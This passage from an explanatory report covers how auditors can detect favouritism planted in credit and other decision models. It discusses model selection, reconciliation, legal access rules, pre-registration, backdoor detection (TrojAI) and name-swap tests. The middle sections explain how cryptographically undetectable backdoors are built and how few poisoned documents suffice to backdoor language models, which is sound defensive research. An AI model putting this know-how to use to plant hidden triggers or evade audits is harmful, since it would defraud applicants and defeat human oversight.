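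Developers are assumed to describe their work vaguely but not to risk the penalties for outright lies. In their documents, they can call an edit "post-processing" and a search for a favourable model "model selection". Querying the model doesn't help much either, because an edited model answers consistently and its answers don't reveal how it got its weights.

An auditor who has the training data and code can retrain the model. If someone edited the weights after the original training, the retrained model will differ from the one in use, and comparing their decisions may reveal who benefited. This check requires the developer to have recorded the random seed and software versions, because otherwise retraining might produce a different model even if nobody edited the weights. It does not detect tampering with the training data, because retraining on the same data reproduces the effects.

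A selected model passes the audit because the code and data that the developer hands over did produce it. The auditor sees one training run, with an unremarkable seed and sensible settings, but not the thousands of runs that the developer discarded.

The auditor could train alternative models to see how unusual the chosen one is. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that could help in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, although they designed it to identify unreliable predictions. They read the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as whole datasets. Their measure, the conflict ratio, is the share of similarly performing models that disagree with the majority decision about one person. If 190 of 200 models refuse an applicant and 10 approve, the ratio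 is 0.05.

They also found that the alternatives have to differ in their training data. In a simulation where they knew the true answer, estimates of the conflict from 10,000 models trained on the same data were far too low. Estimates from 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, were much closer.

An auditor would want to examine applicants whom the lender's model approves and most alternatives refuse. But even a model free of favouritism approves some applicants like this. If the lender's near-equal models disagreed as often as the ones Singh and Castillo built, the auditor's list would include tens of thousands of ordinary applicants.

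### Making two models agree

If two models disagree about an applicant, past outcomes can sometimes show which is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) presents an algorithm based on this idea, called Reconcile. Suppose one model predicts that 30% of a group of applicants will default and another predicts 10%. Nobody can observe an individual's true probability of default, but the lender can count how many people in the group defaulted. If 28% did, the second model is further off, and Reconcile raises its predictions for that group by 18 percentage points. It repeats this for other groups on which the models disagree, until such disagreements cover only a small share of people.

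Each correction improves the Brier score of the model it changes, so the process must end after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections. Here B₁ and B₂ are the starting Brier scores, ε is the gap between two predictions that counts as a disagreement, and the algorithm stops when the share of people the models disagree about falls to α. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested Reconcile on five datasets, including COMPAS, Adult and German credit, and found that it made pairs of ordinary models almost identical.

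Chou and colleagues then tested the reconciliation procedure on models that a manipulator might choose. For each person, they paired the reference model with the near-equal model that most strongly reversed the decision. After reconciliation, both models gave the manipulator's preferred decision in 6.5% of cases in HELOC (1.1% with a randomly chosen partner), 31.0% in COMPAS (7.5%), 8.6% in Adult (1.3%) and 41.9% in German credit (19.9%). Some cases stayed unresolved, including 71.1% of those in Adult where the manipulator chose the partner.

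Part of this gap comes from the counting method. A random partner model often agrees with the reference model about a person from the start, which leaves no reversal to survive. Chou and colleagues deliberately count these cases because the benefit of searching, for a manipulator, is finding a model that disagrees.

Reconcile would be even less useful against a direct edit. When tested, it stopped once the models disagreed about no more than 2% of people. An edit that favours twelve applicants in a million makes the models disagree about only 0.0012% of applicants, so the algorithm would stop before correcting anything.

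### What the law requires

Chou and colleagues also surveyed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in ten settings that include credit, hiring, insurance and bail. They searched with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. Rules in every setting required some documentation, but few guaranteed much more. In most settings, a regulator or court could ask to test the model, and could request or order the release of source code or training data. No setting required developers to register a model search in advance, although some researchers do so voluntarily.

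For consumer credit in the United States, the rules in the survey guarantee only documentation, which doesn't reveal whether a developer edited the model or selected it to change one person's decision. EU rules allow access to the model and its training data on request or in some cases. Idaho's law on risk tools for bail and sentencing guarantees such access. Even under that law, a developer who had picked one model from thousands because it gave the decision they wanted would have no incriminating evidence to hand over.

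### Registering the search in advance

Pre-registration means committing to a plan before doing the work. For a model search, the plan would list the data, the types of model, the settings and seeds to try, and the rule for choosing the final model. An auditor can then follow the plan and check that it produces the model in use.

Chou and colleagues recommend this mainly for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a court case. Registering a single search takes little work, and drug trials already require registered analysis plans. In one of their own tests, they estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. An honest search put the share at 0.32, but models that performed about equally well gave anything from −0.11 to 0.48. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions could exploit that range.

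They consider it a poor fit for systems in continuous use, because developers keep updating the models and even the outcome they want to predict can change unexpectedly. They recommend keeping dated model versions instead, so that a dispute about a decision concerns the model that made it.

This may be too pessimistic, because a plan can describe how updates will be made without predicting each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews such plans for medical devices that use AI. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their planned modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. A manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission each time. The guidance addresses safety, not favouritism, but a lender could similarly register a single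 procedure to cover all its quarterly retraining.

The plan would have to be detailed. Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but they found fewer signs of p-hacking when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

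Pre-registration plans designed for research may also leave out the type of model, which matters here. According to *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), researchers usually don't need to name it in advance to get a valid estimate of the model's performance. That is reasonable if the only concern is an inflated accuracy figure, but a culprit who is free to choose the model can favour someone and still report its accuracy honestly.

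Timing is a harder problem because a lender already has its past loans, whereas researchers in a drug trial register their plan before the data exist. A culprit could privately search for a model that approves the people they want to favour, then register a plan that leads to it. The lender could make this much harder by letting the auditor draw the random seeds after registration, or by choosing the final model using loans whose outcomes were still unknown at registration.

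Other remedies reduce what a culprit can gain from choosing the model. Chou and colleagues suggest committing to a public, general-purpose model with few settings to adjust. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the near-equal models produces. Picking a model to help one borderline person then achieves little, because everyone already gets the most favourable result available. In their tests, this policy was also more accurate than the other ways of resolving disagreements they compared, partly because most released inmates do not return to prison. A lender using the same policy would approve more people who default, and a hospital could not use it to allocate a single liver.

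## Backdoors: hidden triggers and the limits of inspecting a model

A culprit who favours someone by editing or choosing a model has to know in advance who that person is and roughly what their application will contain. A backdoor removes this limit, because whoever can produce its trigger can favour anyone at any later time. Tipton's lottery program, for example, contained no list of winners, so anyone he gave the numbers to could win.

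*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The model decides from the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The company sells these alterations as a "profile-cleaning" service. It might tell a customer, for example, to request $20,003.17 instead of $20,000. The bank's test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because an ordinary application hardly ever contains the trigger.

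### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparing it with an honest training procedure, Train, which takes data and returns a model h. The dishonest version consists of two algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the same data and returns a model h̃ together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns a very similar application x′ that gets the opposite decision. If 1 means approve and −1 means refuse, then h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

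The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from h. Trying every possible key, for example, would take far too long to count as efficient. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that only query the model can't detect it, and white-box undetectable if tests that also inspect the weights can't either.

A backdoor can also have a separate property, non-replicability, which means that someone who has collected many pairs of original and altered applications still can't work out how to alter a new one, so the company's customers could not set up a competing service.

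Undetectable backdoors also undermine tests of robustness. Suppose a training method guarantees that no tiny change to an application can reverse the decision. If someone can undetectably backdoor that method, the bank cannot tell a model with this guarantee from one in which a tiny change to any application can reverse the decision.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

The first construction works for any model. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

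The dishonest company adds a signature checker that runs alongside the loan model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every honest applicant, the original model decides. If it is valid, the checker determines the outcome.

To expose this backdoor by querying the model, an auditor has to find an application that the original and altered models decide differently. Any such application contains a valid signature, so finding one means forging a signature. The construction is also non-replicable, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

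An auditor with the model's weights is in a better position, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not disguise the signature checker. The auditor might notice that part of the network has nothing to do with loans. The checker need not be conspicuous, though, since some signature checkers fit into a neural network only four layers deep. Even an auditor who noticed it could not produce an application that triggers it.

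### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second construction survives full inspection, but only in particular kinds of model. One of them uses random Fourier features. It computes many cosines of randomly weighted sums of the applicant's data, then learns how much weight to give each cosine:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers, bᵢ is a random offset and wᵢ is the learned weight. An honest company draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution (a bell curve), while the dishonest company uses a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction. This regularity means that adding the key to an application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, the shift flips the sign of every cosine and reverses the decision.

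The company uses the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It can even show those numbers to the bank.

The bank can't find the backdoor because any program that reliably could would also break a form of encryption. Someone could take any collection of numbers, build a model from them, and run the program to learn whether the numbers were random or contained the hidden regularity. Telling these apart is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption on this lattice problem because they expect even quantum computers to struggle with it.

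Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for neural networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Finding that backdoor would require detecting a faint pattern planted in random data, a different problem that is believed to be hard.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any | Random Fourier features and networks with one hidden ReLU layer |
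| What the auditor can see without finding it | Answers to queries | Weights, training data and random numbers |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or planted-pattern problems are hard |
| Can outsiders copy a trigger they have seen? | No | Yes |

In the Fourier version, the key is the same for every applicant, so an investigator who obtained one application before and after "cleaning" could find the key by subtracting one version from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

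### How far the result reaches

These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that the backdoors people actually plant are this well hidden. In the second construction, the random features stay fixed after the company draws them, whereas developers of neural networks normally adjust all the weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept for that reason. The white-box constructions also do not cover models built from decision trees, which lenders often prefer.

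Whether a backdoor can have cryptographic protection also depends on the culprit's access to the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data, for example by marking every past loan that contains the trigger as repaid, cannot get this protection. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, an auditor with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too.

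Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, the backdoored models distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained by the auditor did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the backdoored models nor the auditor's models did better than guessing.

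However, the auditor needs examples, and these results required 10,000 triggered inputs. With only ten, both sides performed close to chance, even for the simple trigger. The invented lender has twelve improper approvals in a year, and its auditor doesn't know which they are.

Planting any of the known cryptographic backdoors requires control over something other than the labels, such as the random numbers used in training or the model's weights. A company that builds the lender's model could therefore plant one, but a data supplier who can only change labels could not.

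### Checking the training, training further and adding noise

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it.

The bank could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The proof has to cover the random numbers, because the second construction tampers only with them. The bank could supply these numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The proof also helps only if the bank already knows which procedure it wants, and a bank that hires a company for its expertise does not.

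Alternatively, the bank could train the delivered model a little further on its own data to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, because any neural network can be rewritten as a slightly deeper one that gives identical answers but does not respond to further training. The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any single weight slightly has no effect on its output. Training normally works by measuring those effects and adjusting each weight accordingly, so here it makes no adjustments. A bank that compared the weights before and after training would notice that they had not changed, which would itself be suspicious. Whether the random-number backdoors can survive further training is an open question.

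The third option is to add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. If the trigger is a few odd cents in the requested amount, noise of $50 will mask it. The noise has to be much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but more noise makes decisions on ordinary applications less accurate. A culprit who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that withstands it.

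Noise is even less useful against a secret list of favoured people. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office whose fraud-screening model clears everyone on such a list. The culprit can make the model give the favourable answer for every input close to a listed person's data. Averaging the model's answers over nearby inputs then still gives the favourable answer, and the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

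### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One solution is to run the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one, and use its outputs to work out what the answer for the suspicious input should have been. The model has to be mostly right on these random inputs to pass an accuracy test.

Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of an applicant's data, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The defender picks two random points on a line through the applicant's data. Each point on its own is as random as an ordinary test case, so the model probably scores it correctly. If the points are 3 and 5 units from the applicant in the same direction and score 0.62 and 0.70, the score rises by 0.04 per unit. The applicant's score should be 0.62 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.50, even if the model gives a different score when tested on the applicant directly. The defender repeats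 this with other pairs and takes the median, so that a few corrupted scores don't distort the estimate.

This method removes a trigger and a secret list equally well. The defender only needs to query the model and needs no new labelled data, whereas training a new linear model takes more data the more features there are. But the method magnifies small errors in the scores. If the two scores had been 0.63 and 0.69, each wrong by 0.01, the estimate would have been 0.54, which is wrong by 0.04. In the basic version, the error can grow in proportion to the number of features.

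The guarantee also depends on conditions that the lender may not be able to verify. The correct answers must be close to a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents. Other versions of the method handle polynomials and some simple functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind works for every possible distribution of data. Real applicants cluster around particular combinations of age, income and debt, and whether they repay is unlikely to follow a straight line. The theory is promising, but a lender could not safely rely on it yet.

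### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Most backdoors that researchers study are not cryptographic. They come from poisoned training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, the figure that Banerjee and Aarne cite, the backdoor worked at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned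 ones were needed.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Needing only a constant number of documents makes them easier to poison and harder to check. An auditor sampling at random would have to read about 1.2% of all documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. For the largest model, that is roughly 3 million documents, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each.

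Later training may reduce the threat. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the extensive later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Credit models learn from tables instead of text. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested backdoors on such data, including a loan dataset, in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. They used three neural networks designed for tables and checked the results on two other models, including XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Changing a single feature activated a backdoor almost every time, and accuracy on clean data hardly fell. A trigger could also consist of three ordinary values that never occurred together in the clean data,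 so a check for implausible values would not catch it.

Poisoning 3% of the training records was almost always enough when the trigger used one feature, and some triggers needed 0.4% or less. Because these results are percentages, they don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned records would be enough however large the dataset, as with language models. If the lender trained on 600,000 past loans, 0.4% would be 2,400 records. These would far outnumber the twelve people who benefit and be easier to find. A random sample of about 750 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would have to compare each sampled record with the original application and repayment history, since a poisoned record might look normal by itself.

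### Searching the data and the model

Automated methods can also search for poisoned records. Pleiter and colleagues tried three defences and had most success with Spectral Signatures, which examines the trained model's internal representation of each training example. It finds the direction in which these representations vary most and flags the examples furthest out along it. Poisoned examples often end up there because the model has learned to react strongly to the trigger. But an attacker who adapted to this defence got past it in most cases. The method also requires the training data, which a vendor may not hand over.

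An auditor who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for one small change that makes the model approve a whole set of applications it would otherwise refuse. If the model is a neural network, the auditor can use the slope of its output to adjust the change step by step towards higher scores. An unusually small change that works for nearly every applicant may be a trigger.

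Credit models complicate this search. Raising everyone's income will also turn refusals into approvals, as it should, so the auditor has to separate legitimate influences from planted ones. Models built from decision trees change their output in jumps, so the search has no slope to follow. A signature backdoor has no shared trigger to find, because each application needs its own signature. A model edited to favour one known person has no shared trigger either, because no change to other people's applications would extend the favour to them.

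The third approach compares the suspect model's weights with those of other models. An auditor trains a detector on many models known to be clean or backdoored, and the detector learns which statistical patterns in the weights distinguish the two groups.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

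| Task of the tested models | Best AUC from trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, 2021 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Finding objects in images, 2022–23 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Screening Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect result for language models does not carry over to lending. BAIT, one of the successful methods, looked for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model that has memorised a fixed reply tends to complete it when given the first word. A credit model outputs only a score, so BAIT would have no reply to find.

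The closest match to a credit model was a set of small neural networks that classified PDF files as safe or malicious from a list of features. Two methods that examined only the weights reached AUCs of 0.67 and 0.80. A third, which measured how strongly each input feature influenced the result, reached up to 0.99. This is encouraging for tabular models, although a malware filter and a loan model may go wrong in different ways.

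Reese and colleagues found that detectors often became too specialised to the models they were trained on. Comparing weights worked best when the models were small and there were many reference models. A lender could make its own reference models by training a few hundred on trusted data and planting backdoors in half of them, but the detector would then learn mainly the kinds of backdoor the auditor had thought of.

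Weaker backdoors were sometimes harder to find. In the language-model round, every trigger had to work at least 95% of the time. The evaluators then ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on a small set of models whose triggers worked less often. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. But in a round with question-answering models, most detectors' AUC fell by less than 0.05.

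Clean models also caused false alarms. They can learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these shortcuts behave much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. A lender should want to know about such a shortcut, but finding one isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

False alarms matter more in practice than they did in the competition, where typically about half of the models had backdoors. Suppose only one in 1,000 lending models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

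Removing a suspected backdoor is not yet a reliable alternative. In tests on traffic-sign classifiers, one TrojAI method cut the success rate of triggers to 7%, while the backdoored models still classified 96% of clean images correctly. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders can't be sure that nothing remains.

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reconstructed trigger, because the auditor can then search the lender's past applications for that pattern and check who submitted the matches. If the pattern never occurs, it may be a natural shortcut or a backdoor that nobody has used yet. If it occurs in a dozen approved applications and almost nowhere else, the auditor has a list of people to investigate.

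## Counterfactual testing: changing who the applicant is

An auditor can look for favouritism with a counterfactual test, which means running a case again with only the applicant's identity, or another chosen detail, changed. If the lender's system refuses an application under nearly every identity but approves it for one person, that person deserves a closer look. The auditor needs to be able to query the system, but doesn't need to know how anyone planted the favouritism or have access to the model's weights or training data.

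### From discrimination tests to favouritism tests

Economists have long tested employers in a similar way. In a correspondence audit, they send out fictitious job applications and assign the names at random, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from the names. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) analysed about 84,000 such applications to large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 7% less often than those with distinctively white names. Contact rates for individual first names clustered around two values, one for each group, so the choice of name within a group apparently made little difference.

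Software is easier to test than an employer, because the tester can submit the same file many times. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool for testing software this way. In the paper's example, a bank's software receives each applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount. The software is causally fair with respect to race if changing only the race never changes the decision. The causal discrimination score is the share of possible applications for which changing only the race does change the decision. This score can reveal unfairness that a comparison of approval rates would miss. Suppose the bank approves 30% of each of two groups, choosing at random in one group and choosing the applicants with the most savings in the other. The approval rates are equal, but many applicants would get a different decision if they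 belonged to the other group.

Themis estimates the score by generating random applications and trying other values of the chosen characteristic in each one. That works for race, which has few values, but someone testing the invented lender would have up to a million names to try. Trying 1,000 of them at random would give about a 1.2% chance of including any of the twelve favoured parties. A test for favouritism therefore works best with a list of suspects, such as the staff of the lender and its vendors, their relatives, and the companies they own.

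### The test step by step

1. The auditor takes a real file that the approved rules refuse. A file that everyone gets approved with can't reveal a favour, unless the system also returns a score.
2. The auditor keeps the applicant's merits, such as income, debts and repayment history, exactly as they are.
3. The auditor replaces the identifying details with a suspect's and records the result.
4. The auditor does the same with a set of control identities. These are people with no known connection to the lender who resemble the suspect in age, gender, ethnicity and region.
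5. The auditor subtracts the median control result from the suspect's result, then repeats the procedure on other files.

If S(f, s) is the score that the system gives to file f under the suspect's identity s, and the controls are c₁ to c₂₀, the gap is

D(s, f) = S(f, s) − median[ S(f, c₁), …, S(f, c₂₀) ]

Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 600, and the median control scores 560 on one file. A suspect who scores 561 has a gap of 1, which probably means nothing, but one who scores 742 has a gap of 182 and gets a loan that the controls don't. If the system returns only decisions, the auditor can count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.

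The median is safer than a single control, because that control might also be favoured. It also reduces the effect of individual names' quirks. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that "a name rarely points to one clean attribute", since it can suggest class, age or nationality as well as ethnicity. Researchers can draw on existing pools of names, such as the 320 American first names used in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), with 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

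Some systems also give different answers to identical requests. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, swapped names within the same gender and race, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. It also set out to measure how much answers varied between identical runs, because language models can vary even on settings meant to prevent it. Someone auditing a lender should likewise rerun some files unchanged and ignore gaps no larger than the variation between those runs.

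Testing 500 suspected names on 50 files takes 25,000 queries. Running 20 control names on the same files adds 1,000, for a total of 26,000. This assumes that one set of controls suits every suspect. If the suspects need five different sets, the total rises to 30,000, which is still a small job for an automated credit model. With a fast model and unlimited queries, the auditor could skip the list of suspects and put every applicant's identity on one refused file, which takes a million queries.

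### Correcting for many names

A credit model should ignore who the applicant is. If it also gives the same answer every time it sees the same application, changing only the applicant's identity should not change the result at all, so even one difference is a finding. Statistical tests are needed when ordinary names slightly affect the result, as they can in language models.

Suppose the auditor tests each suspected name on the 50 files and counts how often it scores above the control median. A name the system doesn't favour should do so on about half of the files, and sometimes on many more by chance. If the auditor flags every name whose result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05), testing 500 names that the system doesn't favour could produce about 25 false alarms.

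The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 500 names needs p < 0.0001. To reach that, a name must score above the median on at least 39 of the 50 files. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm among all the names below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/500, and flags the first k names. If twelve names qualify, the cut-off is 0.0012, which corresponds to 37 of the 50 files. Under standard conditions, on average no more than 5% of the flagged names should be false alarms. The correction suits an auditor who will investigate each flagged name further.

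Neither correction deals with a model that slightly but consistently favours an innocent person's name. That name could score one point above the median on all 50 files. So the auditor should also require a gap big enough to matter, such as one that changes the decision on several files.

The share of suspects who are guilty also affects how far an auditor can trust a positive result. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) studied how a regulator could use correspondence audits to identify individual employers that discriminate. In one experiment, an estimated 17% of employers discriminated by race. If the regulator investigated every employer with p < 0.01, most of the accused would be innocent. A stricter rule, with ten applications per job, would catch 7% to 10% of discriminators while accusing fewer than 0.2% of other employers. Even if all twelve favoured parties were among the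 lender's 500 suspects, they would make up only 2.4% of the list, so false alarms would be a bigger danger than in the employer study. But the auditor can run far more than ten files per name, which no regulator could do with a human employer.

### What recent name-swap tests found

To detect a targeted favour, a tester has to distinguish it from the ordinary effect of names, which several recent studies have measured in language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of the smaller gaps were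 no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for fourteen models.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference they measured. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found a similar order effect when 20 models chose between two candidates for something desirable, such as a loan or a promotion. The models picked the first-listed candidate 57.2% of the time, and women 56.4% of the time. An auditor who compares applicants side by side should therefore run each pair in both orders.

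Two of Vohra and Ravikiran's precautions would also help in a search for favouritism. They planted artificial disparities in some of the results to see whether their method would recover them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places in a ranking as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A lender's auditor could add a fictitious favoured party to a copy of the system and check that the swap test finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked that different groups of names had been attached to the same applications. In one comparison the applications differed, and an apparent gap of 0.32 against Black names shrank to 0.01 after correction. A test for favouritism likewise needs to put the suspected favourites and the controls on exactly the same files.

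Counterfactual tests can also change details other than the applicant's name. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real American mortgage applications and changed only two details about the neighbourhood, its relative income and its share of minority residents. The applications contained no names and did not mention race. One of the four small language models they tested refused 54.7% of applications from mainly Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the details described similar white areas.

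*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) separated the effects of different clues to gender in 2,484 résumés. The male versions received average salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher than the female versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and gendered descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic" explained the rest. If an auditor changes the name but leaves other clues to the original applicant's identity, the test may understate favouritism or miss it.

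A planted favour that turns nearly every refusal into an approval would be far larger than these effects, but one that adds only a few points, enough to help a borderline applicant, would be much harder to separate from them.

### Worsening the applicant's merits

The auditor can also keep the applicant's identity and make the application worse. Suppose a suspect and 20 controls each apply with an income of $60,000. The auditor lowers each applicant's income in steps and adds missed payments until the system refuses them. If the median control loses approval at $38,000 and the suspect is still approved at $5,000, something other than merit is probably producing the approval. The auditor doesn't need to know what it is, as long as the changes don't remove it.

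This relies on a credit model responding to merit in the expected direction, a property called monotonicity. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that all credit models should have it for the relevant variables. A higher income, for example, should never increase the predicted risk of default. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an automatic test that needs only query access. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model, searches the tree for cases where greater merit leads to a worse result, and tries those cases on the model itself.

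A standard monotonicity test would miss the suspect who keeps a loan at $5,000, because the decision never changes and so never moves in the wrong direction. Detecting this case requires a comparison with controls. But a monotonicity test could expose a trigger that depends on an exact value. If an income of $41,237 activates a backdoor, raising the income to $42,000 would turn the approval into a refusal, which should never happen in a credit model that has not been tampered with.

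### Comparing near-identical files

The auditor can also look for applicants with almost the same merits who got different answers. Changing one detail about an applicant can create an unrealistic person, for example if changing their race but not their postcode produces a combination that hardly ever occurs. To avoid this, Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match each person with a real one from the other group who has the same repayment outcome. They put financial features such as income and credit score on a common scale, choose the closest match, and reject it if the distance is too large.

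To look for favouritism, an auditor would drop the requirement that the two people belong to different groups and the one about repayment, because a refused applicant has no repayment outcome. An approved applicant whose 20 closest matches were all refused would be worth investigating. This comparison uses actual decisions, so it can detect an override or a lowered threshold as well as a tampered model. It works poorly close to the threshold, where a system without favouritism may approve an applicant with 601 points and refuse one with 599.

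The auditor can supplement the real matches by making small artificial changes to applicants' files. If a request for $20,003.17 is approved but the same request for $20,003.18 is refused, the odd cents may be a trigger. The auditor could automatically make a few such changes to all 600,000 approved files and list those whose scores fall sharply. This would not expose a secret list of the kind Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues described, where the model favours every input close to a listed person's data, so a slightly changed file would still be favoured.

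### What a swap test can miss

Many credit models never receive the applicant's name, so swapping names produces a gap of zero for every applicant, even if the wider system favours some of them. The culprit could instead identify a favoured party through a date of birth, an account number or an employer, so the auditor should replace all of these together. An address is harder to replace because it may legitimately affect the decision through the value of the property, so the controls need similar addresses.

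The trigger may also be unrelated to identity, like the combination of three ordinary values that Pleiter and colleagues used. If an application has 20 fields with ten possible values each, there are 1.14 million combinations of three values to try on a single file, and about 1.55 billion combinations of five.

Favouritism can come from an exception list or a manager's override, both of which are outside the model, so the auditor has to test the whole decision system, from the application form to the final letter. Correspondence audits already work this way. Kline and colleagues gave their fictitious applicants phone numbers and email addresses, then waited up to 30 days to see whether the employer contacted them.

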